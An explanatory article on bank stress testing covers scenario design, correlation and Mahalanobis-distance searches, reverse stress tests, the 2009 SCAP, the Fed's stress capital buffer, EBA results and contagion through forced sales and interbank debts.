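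The Bank of England decided in 2015 to make its regular scenario harsher when risks were building up and milder after they had passed. Suppose property prices could plausibly drop to 80 on some index in a crisis. If they now stand at 100, the scenario has to include a fall of 20%. If a boom takes them to 120, the fall has to be 33%. Banks then need more capital during the boom, and they can use some of it to keep lending in the slump.

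The American floor of 10% unemployment works similarly but is automatic, whereas the British policy depends more on the judgement of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. The committee can respond to dangers that no rule covers, but it can also fail to recognise a boom, as many authorities did before 2008.

In the Bank of England's 2025 scenario, British output falls by 5%, unemployment rises to 8.5% and house prices fall by 28%. These figures are not far from the American ones, but inflation reaches 10% and the Bank raises its interest rate to 8%, whereas short-term rates in the American scenario fall almost to zero. Both are coherent scenarios of a severe recession, and a bank that survives one could fail in the other.

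### What "coherent" means, and whether it removes correlations

A scenario is coherent if one chain of events could produce all its numbers at the dates given. Some requirements are arithmetic. For example, nominal output growth has to match real growth plus inflation. Others come from economics. For example, 10% unemployment alongside booming wages and consumption would need a special explanation. The order of events also matters. In the 2026 scenario, share prices reach their lowest point a year before unemployment peaks, because investors react faster than employers.

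To write a coherent scenario, the supervisor still needs estimates of how the variables move together, even though the scenario specifies directly what happens to them. A relationship like Okun's law is one such estimate.

A simplified example shows the connection. Suppose that unemployment changes over a year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and house prices with a standard deviation of 8%. Let r be the correlation between rises in unemployment and falls in house prices. If an economist fits a straight line to the data, the expected fall in house prices is

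Expected fall = r × (8 / 1.5) × rise in unemployment

If the correlation r between rises in unemployment and falls in house prices is 0.5, a 5.5-point rise in unemployment goes with a fall of about 15% in house prices. If r is 0.8, the fall is about 23%. An economist who calculates house prices this way to write a coherent scenario is assuming a value for the correlation, even if the scenario doesn't mention it.

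A supervisor can't settle these questions from past recessions alone. Between the end of 2000 and the end of 2001, according to the data the Federal Reserve published with its scenarios, US unemployment rose from 3.9% to 5.5% and share prices fell by 12%, but house prices rose by 7%. A supervisor who used 2001 as a guide would write a recession in which mortgages were safe, unlike in 2008. The Board's rule for house prices follows 2008 because the Board wants to know whether banks could survive a fall in house prices, not because every recession causes one.

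This freedom is an advantage over an estimated correlation. A supervisor can impose a larger fall in house prices than any equation would predict from unemployment, without waiting for a crisis to appear in the data. The supervisor also has to describe only how variables move in bad times, whereas a correlation estimated over many years mixes good and bad times. Haldane found that the way variables move together can differ greatly between the two.

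A scenario takes about as many numbers to specify as a set of correlations. The Board's scenario gives paths for 28 variables over 13 quarters, or 364 numbers, and the same variables have 378 pairwise correlations. But outsiders can dispute the scenario's numbers more easily than the correlations.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) responds to five comments on its draft scenario for 2026. One commenter considered the scenario and the market shock too severe and implausible under current market conditions, and the Fed reduced the shock for some mortgage securities and commodities in the final version. Another tried to reproduce the paths for output, inflation and interest rates from the Board's published equations but could not. Although a scenario's numbers are easy to see, the relationships that produced them may be almost as obscure as a correlation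 matrix.

### Searching for the worst plausible case

Even a careful committee may overlook the combination of events that would hurt a particular bank most. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer et al., 2009) proposes using a computer to search for it. The analyst decides how far from normal conditions a scenario can be and still count as plausible, and the computer finds the scenario within that limit that causes the largest loss.

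This requires a measure of distance that covers several variables at once. Breuer and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis. For one variable, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. The Basel formula can be seen as a search of this kind with a single variable, since M = −3.09 is the worst state of the economy within a distance of 3.09. For several variables, the distance is

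D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of the variables' values in the scenario, and μ is the list of the variables' averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that combines the variables' standard deviations with the correlations between them.

With two variables, the formula is easier to read. Let u be the rise in unemployment and h the fall in house prices, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and let r again be the correlation between them. Then

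D = √((u² − 2ruh + h²) / (1 − r²))

Suppose r is 0.5. A scenario in which unemployment rises by two standard deviations and house prices fall by two has a distance of 2.3. If house prices instead rise by two standard deviations, so that h is −2, the distance is 4. The moves are equally large, but the second scenario counts as less plausible because it goes against the usual pattern. If r were zero, both scenarios would have a distance of 2.8.

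Now take a bank that loses £2 billion for each point by which unemployment rises and £500 million for each 1% by which house prices fall. With the standard deviations used above (1.5 points and 8%), its loss in billions of pounds is 3u + 4h. The largest loss within a distance of k is

k × √(3² + 4² + 2r × 3 × 4)

Banks use the same square root to add up risks with a correlation matrix. The table shows the worst scenario within a distance of 3 for different values of r.

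| Correlation r | Rise in unemployment | Fall in house prices | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 points | 19% | £15.0bn |
| 0.5 | 3.7 points | 22% | £18.2bn |
| 0.8 | 4.2 points | 23% | £19.9bn |

The search produces a scenario that the bank's directors can discuss and that suits their particular bank; a bank with few mortgages would get a different one. With dozens of variables and more complicated losses, the search can also find a combination that no committee would have thought of. But it depends on the correlation matrix as much as the older methods did. If an analyst estimates r at zero in calm years and it is 0.8 in a crisis, the worst case they find will be too mild by about a quarter.

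The limit is also hard to choose. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, about 99% of outcomes lie within a distance of 3 when there are two variables, but only 47% do when there are ten, because each added variable is another way for an outcome to be unusual. A limit that marks a serious crisis with two variables would therefore exclude more than half of all outcomes with ten. The search can also combine only the variables on the analyst's list, so it will miss a pandemic or a cyberattack unless someone has included its effects.

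### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed, or has lost a certain amount of capital, and works out what could have caused this. Britain's Financial Services Authority made such tests compulsory for banks after the crisis. For its 2026 test of geopolitical risk, the ECB chose a fall of 3 percentage points in the CET1 ratio and asked each bank to find events that would cause it.

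Suppose the bank in the example fails if it loses £20 billion. A 10-point rise in unemployment would cause that loss, as would a 40% fall in house prices or countless mixtures of the two. The most plausible mixture is the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. If r is 0.5, that is a 4.1-point rise in unemployment with a 24% fall in house prices, at a distance of 3.3.

If the variables are also normally distributed, the chance of losing at least £20 billion is about one in 2,000 a year. It would be one in 32,000 if the correlation were zero, and about one in 760 if it were 0.8. The bank can therefore find out what would destroy it without knowing the correlation, but it needs the correlation to estimate how likely that is.

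In practice, managers and risk staff usually discuss what could go wrong, and rarely treat the exercise as geometry. A small bank may realise that all its routes to failure involve one town, one large depositor or one supplier of computer systems. This is useful to know even if nobody can put a probability on it. A standard recession scenario might never have revealed it, because a supervisor writes one scenario for many banks and knows less about each bank than its own staff do.

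The weakness is that the bank also chooses the answer. Managers who don't want to change their business can pick a route to failure so extreme that nobody would expect them to prepare for it. The same incentives kept banks' own scenarios mild before 2008. A supervisor can compare banks' answers and ask why one left out a danger that all its competitors mentioned.

### Why one scenario is not enough

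The problem with relying on a single scenario is clearest with interest rates, which can't rise and fall at the same time. When rates fall, a bank with many long-term bonds gains because those bonds pay more interest than new ones, while a bank that lends at variable rates loses income. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that lower long-term rates can make its scenario harder or easier, depending on the bank.

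Two hypothetical banks would each lose £6 billion on loans in a severe recession. Bank A also owns long-term bonds, which would lose £5 billion in value if interest rates rose and gain £5 billion if they fell. Bank B lends at variable rates, so its income would rise by £2 billion if rates rose and drop by the same amount if they fell.

| Scenario | Bank A's total loss | Bank B's total loss |
|---|---|---|
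| Recession with falling rates | £1bn | £8bn |
| Recession with inflation and rising rates | £11bn | £4bn |

If each bank can afford to lose £10 billion, a supervisor who tests only the first scenario will pass both and judge Bank A much safer. But Bank A fails in the second scenario. Making the first recession deeper would be a poor way to reveal this weakness, because loan losses would have to rise from £6 billion to more than £15 billion before Bank A failed, and Bank B would have failed long before that.

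The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2023 had falling interest rates while actual rates were rising steeply. Until 2019 the Fed had a regular way to avoid this, because it also published a milder "adverse" scenario, which in 2015 featured higher inflation and rapidly rising interest rates. Congress removed the requirement for a third scenario in 2018, and the Board then dropped the adverse scenario. The Bank of England used two scenarios in 2024, one with rising interest rates and one with falling rates. Its own staff ran that test without new calculations by the banks.

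The Board has partly reversed course. Under the rules of September 2026, banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count, as 鲍 reports. This deals with the problem for traded securities, but the ordinary loans of all the banks in the test are still tested against only one recession.

More scenarios mean more work for banks and supervisors, and the supervisor also has to decide how to combine the results. If only the worst result counts, each new scenario can raise a bank's capital requirement but never lower it, so banks will have reason to oppose every addition. Averaging all the results would hide the weakness that the extra scenarios were meant to find, since Bank A and Bank B have the same average loss of £6 billion. With four or five scenarios, a supervisor could average each bank's two worst results, which would keep most of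 the warning without letting one extreme scenario determine the outcome. The variety of scenarios matters more than the number, because Bank A would still have passed a test of five recessions of different depths if interest rates fell in all of them.

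## From a scenario to a capital requirement

Once supervisors have written a scenario, they estimate what it would cost each bank. For each of nine consecutive quarters, the Fed estimates the bank's losses and income and updates its capital. It then finds the quarter with the lowest CET1 ratio. Most of this is ordinary accounting. The difficult part is the loss models, which use unemployment and house prices to estimate how many loans would go unpaid.

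### From unemployment to a loss on one loan

The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework* sets out the steps. For mortgages, credit cards, company loans and several other large groups, the loss to expect in each quarter is

Expected loss = PD × loss share × exposure

Here PD, the probability of default, covers a single quarter under the scenario's conditions. The exposure is what the borrower would owe at default. It can exceed today's debt because companies in trouble often draw on unused credit lines.

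A company might owe $8 million in normal times, with a PD of 0.5% a quarter and a loss share of 40%, which gives an expected loss of $16,000. In the recession, the PD might rise to 2%, the loss share to 50% and the exposure to $10 million. The expected loss would then be $100,000, more than six times as much. The three numbers rise together, so an analyst who multiplied their long-run averages would underestimate the average loss. The scenario accounts for this link because the analyst estimates all three numbers for the same recession.

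If national unemployment reached 10%, the rate would be higher in some places and lower in others, so some of the loss models use projections for each state or county. For student loans, small-business loans and a few other groups, the Fed does not estimate a PD and instead projects the loss rate directly from how past losses moved with the economy.

Banks must also set money aside before borrowers default. The Fed assumes that a bank's reserves at the end of each quarter must cover the next four quarters of loan losses. A nine-quarter test therefore needs 13 quarters of projected losses, and the bank records much of the cost of the recession before the losses occur.

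The Fed then adds the losses from the market shock and the counterparty default, counting all of them in the first quarter. It offsets the losses with the bank's income from interest and fees, minus its running costs. The Fed projects most of these amounts from 23 components, and also deducts losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The after-tax result raises or lowers the bank's capital.

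The Fed assumes that the bank's assets stay at their present level throughout the test. Otherwise a bank could improve its result by planning to stop lending in a recession, which would make the recession worse if many banks did it. Until 2020 the Fed assumed that banks' assets would grow. Some critics wanted to keep that assumption, arguing that banks' assets have grown during past periods of stress.

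The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) gives the totals for the 32 banks in the June 2026 test:

| Nine quarters, 32 banks | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Income before losses | 719.0 |
| Provisions for loan losses | −634.7 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Profit before tax | 1.2 |

The banks roughly break even over the whole period, but their combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter, then recovers to 12.7%. Because the losses come early while income accrues steadily, the low point depends on timing as well as the size of the losses.

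### Why the losses add up in full

A bank that combines its risks with a correlation matrix gets a diversification benefit, which cut the total from 120 to 86 in the earlier example. A stress test does not apply this reduction. In the 2026 scenario, the banks lose $203 billion on credit cards and $77 billion on commercial property in the same recession, so the Fed adds the two losses.

There is a mathematical reason why this needs no correlation parameter. Let S be the scenario and L₁ and L₂ the losses on two groups of loans. Then

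E(L₁ + L₂ given S) = E(L₁ given S) + E(L₂ given S)

where E means the expected, or average, value. This holds whether the two losses are independent, closely linked or anything in between. Correlation affects how far the total may stray from its average, but not the average itself.

A bank still benefits from diversification if some of its assets do better in the scenario. For example, interest rates fall in the 2026 recession scenario, and the rise in bond prices adds about $43 billion to the banks' capital.

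All the banks face the same scenario too. A bank that runs its own test can assume it would sell a division to a healthy rival, but supervisors who test every large bank at once can see how many healthy rivals would be left. They can also add up the banks' shortfalls to find how much capital the whole system needs, which was the figure the US authorities wanted most in early 2009.

### The 2009 test

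SCAP covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. The Fed published the results in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program: Overview of Results* (2009).

The firms made the first estimates. Supervisors gave them a range of two-year loss rates for each type of loan: 3–4% for mortgages to reliable borrowers, 21–28% for subprime mortgages, and 18–20% for credit cards. A firm could depart from the range if it had evidence that its own loans were different. Supervisors then checked the estimates against their own benchmarks and set the final figures. Five firms with large trading operations also had to apply the market shocks of late 2008 to their positions.

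In the adverse scenario the firms lost 9.1% of their loans in two years, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in the worst years of the 1930s. Their losses totaled $599 billion, including $186 billion on mortgages and home equity loans and $99 billion on trading. They had $363 billion of other resources to absorb these losses, which was their income after costs minus what they would need to add to reserves.

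The supervisors found that ten of the 19 firms needed another $185 billion of capital in total, even though the 19 together seemed to have plenty. The difference between the two figures is $236 billion, and at the end of 2008 the firms had $837 billion of Tier 1 capital, then the regulators' main measure.

### Why the shortfall was in common equity

Only $413 billion of the $837 billion was common equity. Most of the rest was preferred shares and similar securities, whose owners receive a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shareholders. The US Treasury held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 firms. Common equity takes losses first, so investors who feared for a bank's survival would look at how much common equity it had left.

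The supervisors therefore set two conditions for the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital had to be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, and the common equity within it had to be at least 4% of those assets. A rough calculation for all the firms together and for Citigroup shows the difference.

| $ billion | All 19, Tier 1 | All 19, common | Citigroup, Tier 1 | Citigroup, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at the end of 2008 | 837 | 413 | 119 | 23 |
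| Losses | −599 | −599 | −105 | −105 |
| Other resources | +363 | +363 | +49 | +49 |
| Capital left | 600 | 176 | 63 | −33 |
| Required | 469 | 313 | 60 | 40 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +132 | −136 | +3 | −73 |

Citigroup just meets the condition on total Tier 1 capital, but its common equity runs out well before the scenario ends. Its official shortfall was $92.6 billion, half the total for all firms. That is more than one would calculate from the table, because the supervisors also allowed for taxes, dividends on preferred shares and assets that new accounting rules would bring onto the balance sheet.

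Even with exact figures, supervisors could not have calculated the $185 billion from the totals for all 19 firms. By the same rough method, American Express would have ended the scenario with $6.6 billion more common equity than it needed. In the total, that surplus offsets part of Citigroup's shortfall, even though American Express would not have given Citigroup the money. Supervisors have to calculate each firm's need separately, count any surplus as zero, and then add the results. The same problem affects any combined ratio, including the Fed's 11.2% for 2026.

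By the time the Fed published the results in May 2009, the capital need had dropped from $185 billion to $75 billion. The firms had earned more than expected in the first quarter, sold businesses and changed the make-up of their capital. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of the $110 billion reduction, largely because it was exchanging preferred shares for ordinary ones. The exchange meant more of Citigroup's investors would share in the first losses, but it brought in no new money, so the total reduction does not measure how much new capital the firms raised.

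### From dividends to the stress capital buffer

Many banks had kept paying large dividends well into the crisis. SCAP was a single exercise and did not prevent a bank from raising capital one year and paying it out the next. CCAR, the yearly review that began in 2011, closed this gap.

Each bank submitted the dividends and share buybacks it planned for the next nine quarters, and the Federal Reserve assumed the bank would carry out all of them even in the severe recession. A bank whose capital fell too low in this test could not go ahead with its plan. The Fed's *Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* (2014) also required banks to show how they would keep their common equity above 5% of risk-weighted assets under stress.

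The Fed also judged how the largest and most complex banks identified and measured their risks, and could object to a bank's capital plan if it found these methods poor, even if the bank had enough capital. Poor methods don't show up in a capital ratio, and a bank that doesn't know what it owns will send the supervisor bad data and may pass the test as a result. But a judgement about management is harder to predict and to challenge than a number, and in 2019 the Fed gave up this power over most banks.

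In 2020 it also ended the yearly yes-or-no decision on the numbers. The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) turned the test result into a capital requirement that applies all year, the stress capital buffer:

Buffer = (starting CET1 ratio − lowest CET1 ratio in the test) + (four quarters of planned dividends / risk-weighted assets)

The buffer is never less than 2.5%. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion and plans to pay ordinary dividends of $1 billion a quarter. In the test, its CET1 ratio falls by 2.6 percentage points, from 12.0% to 9.4%. A year of dividends is $4 billion, or 0.8% of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is their sum, 3.4%, and adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 7.9%. A bank that only just met the requirement could go through the scenario, pay a year of dividends and still have a CET1 ratio of 4.5%.

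The buffer depends on how far the bank's capital ratio falls, not on its level. If the bank had started at 15.0% and fallen to 12.4%, its buffer would be the same. A bank that drops below its requirement does not fail, but faces limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses that tighten as the shortfall grows.

Several critics thought the new formula too lenient on payouts. If the bank in the example also planned buybacks of $1 billion a quarter, the Fed would previously have deducted up to $18 billion of dividends and buybacks over nine quarters, or 3.6% of risk-weighted assets. Now it deducts only four quarters of dividends, or $4 billion. The Fed relied on the automatic limits to stop the other payouts in a crisis. It kept the dividends in the formula partly because they are highest in good times, when it wants banks to build up capital.

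The test currently makes no difference to the requirement for many banks. Of the 33 banks in the Federal Reserve's capital requirements for 2026, 14 have the minimum buffer of 2.5%, the same as the fixed buffer that applied before 2020. Citigroup's buffer is higher, at 3.6%. Adding the 4.5% minimum and a 3.5% surcharge for its importance to the global financial system gives a total requirement of 11.6%.

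The 2026 test did not change any of these buffers, because the Fed had frozen them until 2027 while it revised its loss models. The freeze matters most for First Citizens, whose CET1 ratio fell from 11.2% to 6.7% in the test. That drop would normally mean a buffer of at least 4.5%, but the bank was new to the test, so its buffer is still 2.5%. From 2028 the Fed will use the average of a bank's last two tests, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

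### The European method

The Fed now runs its own loss models on data the banks supply. In Europe, as in SCAP, the banks do much of the calculation. European banks apply their own loss models to the common scenario under EBA rules, and supervisors challenge the results. The EBA (2025) calls this a "constrained bottom-up" exercise.

A bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does, but it has a reason to understate its losses. Many of the constraints are meant to limit this understatement. Banks must assume that the size and mix of their assets stay the same for three years, so they cannot reduce their projected losses by assuming they will sell risky loans. The rules also set minimum losses for trading positions and for lawsuits and other operational failures, and they cap the income banks can project from clients who trade in a falling market.

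The EBA has gradually taken over some of the projection work from banks. It has projected fee income centrally since 2023, and in 2025 it introduced binding formulas for interest income. The EBA's *2025 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2025) explains that banks' own projections of interest income had often been close to the limits set by the rules. If those limits were determining the results, having 64 banks calculate them separately added little.

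Banks still estimate most loan losses themselves, with uneven success. Some have no industry-specific loss models, although the 2025 scenario hit manufacturing and farming harder than other sectors. The EBA compared banks' projections of misconduct costs with what they later paid and found that banks tended to underestimate the second year's costs.

Supervisors use the results of the European test, which has no pass or fail, in their yearly review of each bank, where they can set extra capital requirements and question its dividend plans. An American bank can work out its buffer from the published result and its own dividends, whereas in Europe supervisors use their judgement to decide how a result affects a bank's requirement.

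### The results of 2025 and 2026

In the EBA's 2025 test, 64 banks with about three-quarters of the EU's banking assets lost €547 billion over three years. Loans accounted for €394 billion of this and market losses for €98 billion. The combined CET1 ratio fell from 15.8% to 12.1%. Every bank stayed above its CET1 requirement, though 17 would have had to limit dividends or bonuses in at least one year.

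In the 2023 test, losses were smaller, at €496 billion, but the capital ratio fell further, by 4.8 points. Banks did better in 2025 mainly because higher interest rates had raised their income. Income also reduced the market losses. Banks lost €187 billion in the first-year shock and recovered almost half of it from assumed earnings on clients' trades.

The American result for June 2026 looks better still. The 32 banks lost $708 billion in the scenario, but their combined CET1 ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and all of them stayed above the 4.5% minimum. According to the Federal Reserve, the ratio fell by between 2.1 and 2.8 points in the yearly tests from 2020 to 2024, and by 1.8 points in 2025.

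The American and European results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that American banks are more than twice as safe as European ones. The European scenario has inflation and moderately rising interest rates, while the American one has rates falling almost to zero. The EBA's figure is for the end of the third year and the Fed's for the worst quarter. The two authorities also use different rules for income and for risk-weighted assets.

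Comparisons between years are not much more reliable. The test covered 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026. The Fed also partly attributed the small fall in 2025 to "unintended volatility" in its loss models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). The Fed used largely the same loss models in 2026, so some of that distortion may remain.

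Projected loan losses rose in 2026 because banks had lent about 10% more and parts of the scenario were harsher, but higher interest income more than offset the increase. The Federal Reserve says its current loss models project more income in a recession when banks have recently earned more. Banks will therefore tend to look stronger in the test after a few good years, whether or not those earnings would survive a real recession. This is a milder form of the problem Haldane found in 2009, when banks had fitted their loss models to a calm decade.

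The result does show that the banks as a group have a large margin for error. At the low point they are 6.7 points above the minimum, or about $840 billion. If everything else stayed the same, loan losses would have to be more than twice the Fed's estimate to use that up. The margin is much thinner at some banks, such as First Citizens with 2.2 points, and a bank could lose its depositors' trust long before its ratio fell to the 4.5% minimum.

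### Errors that the loss models share

The loss rates in 2009 and 2026 differ most for mortgages.

| Loss rate | SCAP, two years | 2026 test, nine quarters |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| Second mortgages and home equity loans | 13.8% | 3.2% |
| Company loans | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| Commercial property | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Credit cards | 22.5% | 17.1% |
| All loans | 9.1% | 6.9% |

House prices fall by 30% in the 2026 scenario, yet banks lose only 1.5% on first mortgages. A lower rate than in 2009 is reasonable, since many of the loans then were subprime. But supervisors in 2009 expected losses of 3–4% even on loans to reliable borrowers. At those rates, the banks would lose between $22 billion and $38 billion more today.

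An error like this would affect every mortgage lender in the test, because the Fed applies the same loss models to all of them. Ten of the 32 banks have a credit card loss rate of exactly 17.4%, which suggests that the Fed gave them a common rate rather than estimating each one separately. Using the same models makes the banks' results comparable, but it also means that errors do not average out across banks.

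Errors in the loss estimates may not average out across loan types. The Fed divides loans into seven groups. If its estimate for each group is typically wrong by a tenth and the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by about $29 billion. If all seven estimates are too low by a tenth, the total will be too low by $62 billion. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, since all the loss models rely on data from the same few recessions. The Fed has removed the correlation between losses from the calculation, but a correlation between errors remains, and nobody publishes an estimate of it.

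European banks estimate losses with their own models, so some mistakes should be less uniform across banks. However, all 64 banks use the same scenario, and they now use the EBA's formulas for interest income.

### Links that remain within the scenario

Even if the loss models are right on average, the Fed's calculation gives only the expected loss in the scenario, and the actual loss could be higher. With thousands of independent borrowers, the difference would be small. But borrowers are independent within a scenario only if the scenario specifies everything that affects many of them at once, which 28 variables cannot do. Two recessions with the same unemployment and house prices could differ in which industries collapse or how much the government helps households.

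In a recession, each of the bank's hundred borrowers has a 14% chance of default, so a stress test would project 14 defaults. If the bank has enough capital to survive 19 defaults, and defaults are independent once the recession has begun, there is still about a 6% chance that 20 or more borrowers default and the bank fails.

Suppose recessions come in two equally likely kinds, which look the same in the scenario's variables. In one kind, the government supports borrowers and 8% of them default. In the other, it does not, and 20% default. The average is still 14%, so the stress test would project 14 defaults, as before. But the chance that the bank fails in a recession rises to about 27%.

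A supervisor can reduce this danger by writing separate scenarios for the two kinds of recession, if someone has thought to distinguish them. Otherwise the bank needs more capital than the expected loss in the scenario. To decide how much more, the supervisor must again estimate how strongly defaults move together, this time within the recession.

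## Losses that spread from bank to bank

A supervisor who notices a hidden common cause of losses can include it in a stress scenario. Contagion is harder to include because it depends on what banks do after they start losing money.

In a standard test, the supervisor fixes the paths of unemployment, house prices and share prices before anyone calculates a loss. If the banks turn out to be much weaker than expected, share prices in the scenario still fall by 58% and no further. Real banks would react by selling assets and lending less, which would push prices and the economy down again. Economists call the further losses from such reactions second-round effects. The Fed and the EBA exclude most of them by holding each bank's assets constant, so no bank is ever forced to sell. *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing* (Cont and Schaanning, 2017) quotes Vítor Constâncio,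 then vice-president of the ECB, conceding that in these tests "no bank reaction is considered".

Stress tests do include some contagion. Trading banks in the American test must assume that a counterparty defaults, and price falls modelled on 2008 include the effect of that year's forced sales. But those price falls would be the same whether today's banks could comfortably keep their assets or all had to sell at once.

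### Unpaid debts

Economists disagreed about whether close links between banks make it more or less likely that one bank's unpaid debts will bring down others. Some argued that a loss does little harm when many creditors share it, while others argued that each extra link gives failure another way to spread. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that both can be right, depending on the size of the first loss.

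They analysed a theoretical system of n identical banks that owe one another money. Each bank has to pay its depositors and other outside creditors before it repays other banks. Let s be the amount that a bank can spare after paying these outside creditors in a normal year. One bank then suffers a loss, and the critical size of that loss is

Critical loss = n × s

The critical loss is the spare money of all the banks together. Suppose ten banks have £1 billion each to spare, so the critical loss is £10 billion. Suppose also that they owe one another large sums and that a failing bank can raise nothing by selling its long-term investments. The table shows how many banks fail in three patterns of lending.

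| Loss at one bank | Every bank owes money to all the others | Ring: each bank owes money to only one other | Two separate groups of five, closely linked inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6bn | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| £12bn | 10 | 10 | 5 |

After a loss of £6 billion, the first bank uses up its own £1 billion of capital and is £5 billion short on its debts. If it owes the money equally to nine other banks, each loses about £0.56 billion and survives. In a ring, where each bank owes money only to the next, a single creditor loses the whole £5 billion, absorbs £1 billion and passes on the other £4 billion. Five banks fail before the loss is fully absorbed.

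A loss of £12 billion is more than the ten banks can absorb between them. If they are all linked, each of the nine creditors loses over £1.2 billion and fails. If the banks form two separate groups of five, one group fails and its depositors bear the rest of the loss, but the other five banks are safe. However, a group of five can absorb only £5 billion, so a loss of £6 billion destroys it, although all ten banks linked together could have absorbed it.

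Real banks differ in size and in what they owe, so this formula can't give the critical loss for an actual banking system. But the result implies that if a closely linked system has absorbed every bank failure for decades, that record is weak evidence about what a larger failure would do. The Austrian data, in which contagion was rare but occasionally devastating, fit this pattern.

### Forced sales

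Losses can also spread between banks that have never lent to each other, if they own the same assets. Suppose Bank A has assets of £100 billion and capital of £5 billion. Its leverage, or assets divided by capital, is 20. If it loses £1 billion, its assets fall to £99 billion and its capital to £4 billion, which raises its leverage to almost 25. To return to 20, it can keep only 20 × £4 billion = £80 billion of assets, so it sells £19 billion, 19 times its loss, and repays debt with the money.

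If each £1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.05%, Bank A's £19 billion sale lowers it by 0.95%. Assuming Bank A got the old price for what it sold, it loses another £0.76 billion (0.95% of £80 billion) on the assets it kept. Bank B owns £100 billion of the same assets, also has capital of £5 billion, and was untouched by the first shock. It loses £0.95 billion, nearly as much as Bank A lost at the start. Its leverage is now above 24, and if it follows the same rule, it has to sell £18 billion.

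| £ billion | Sold by both banks | Fall in price | Bank A's capital | Bank B's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first shock | | | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Round 1 | 19.0 | 0.95% | 3.24 | 4.05 |
| Round 2 | 32.5 | 1.62% | 2.19 | 2.73 |
| Round 3 | 45.0 | 2.25% | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| When sales have died out | | | 0.50 | 0.63 |

By the end, the two banks have lost £8.9 billion of their £10 billion of capital. A standard stress test would have shown a loss of £1 billion at Bank A and none at Bank B.

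The example probably exaggerates, because it assumes that banks restore their old leverage after even a small loss. Cont and Schaanning doubt that a bank would do this in a crisis, when selling is expensive. They assume that a bank sells only when a loss pushes it over a regulatory limit. If that limit is the international one, a leverage of about 33, Bank A could lose £2 billion without selling anything. If it lost £2.5 billion, it would have to sell about £19 billion of assets to get slightly below the limit again. Under their assumption, small shocks cause no contagion, but somewhat larger ones can cause a lot.

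### Withdrawn funding

Depositors who doubt a bank have a reason to withdraw their money before others do, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. A bank worried about its own supply of cash may also refuse to renew its usual loans to other banks and to clients, which Haldane called liquidity hoarding.

The three channels reinforce one another. A bank that loses its funding has to sell assets, the sales reduce the value of similar assets held by others, and the lower values make lenders suspicious of more banks.

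### Forced sales in European stress-test data

Cont and Schaanning simulated forced sales with the EBA's data on what 90 European banks owned. In their main scenario, property loans in Spain lose between 0% and 20% of their value. Banks can't sell such loans quickly, so a bank that exceeds the leverage limit sells bonds and other securities. The sales lower prices, which may push other banks over the limit. The simulation repeats this process for up to 20 rounds.

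One study used trading volumes and past volatility to estimate how far sales would lower the price of each type of security. By its estimates, selling €10 billion over about four weeks would lower the price of US government bonds by only 0.002%, but Portuguese government bonds by about 0.6%. When the study's simulation used one figure for all assets, as some earlier studies had, the losses were much larger.

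In the simulation, a 1% loss on Spanish property loans caused hardly any forced sales, but above a tipping point of about 4% or 5%, losses from forced sales could account for as much as 80% of all losses. An ordinary supervisory test would correspond to an estimated loss of 4–10% on these loans, so the tipping point was within the range that supervisors already considered plausible. At losses of 5–10%, up to ten banks had enough capital to survive the initial losses but not the forced sales that followed. Others ran out of securities to sell while they were still solvent.

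HSBC had less than €0.5 billion of Spanish property loans. When such loans lost 5.5% in the simulation, HSBC still lost €2.7 billion because it owned some of the same securities as the banks that had to sell. Supervisors sometimes suggest allowing for contagion by making the scenario harsher. This can produce the right total, but it assigns the losses to the wrong banks. Even if HSBC's Spanish property loans had become worthless, it would have lost less than €0.5 billion on them.

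The size of these losses is much less certain than the mechanism. When Cont and Schaanning gave banks between one and 100 days to sell, the outcome of a large shock ranged from a loss of 10–15% of the banks' capital to the failure of all of them. European banks also have more capital now. The average capital ratio at the start of the EBA's 2011 test, which served as the yardstick for severity, was 8.9%, compared with 15.8% in 2025, although the definition of capital has changed. But when Pekárek (2022) ran a similar simulation with newer data in *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, forced sales still added 69% to the losses in the EBA's 2018 test.

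A supervisor could use such a simulation to choose the stress scenario. Schaanning and Cont, in *Measuring systemic risk*, compared the EBA's 2016 scenario with the one that would have caused the most contagion, given what the banks owned. They concluded that the EBA's scenario did not precisely target the banks' weaknesses. A scenario can describe a severe recession and still leave out the assets that many banks would have to sell at the same time.

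### Asking firms what they would do

Every simulation needs a rule for how banks react, and the two rules above give very different results. Haldane suggested in 2009 that the authorities should ask the banks how they would react. Each bank would calculate its losses in a common scenario and report its response, such as selling assets or hoarding cash. The authorities would work out how these responses affected everyone else, and the banks would then go through a second round that included those effects. Haldane called this a "hybrid stress test-cum-war game" and noted that one or two countries had already tried something similar.

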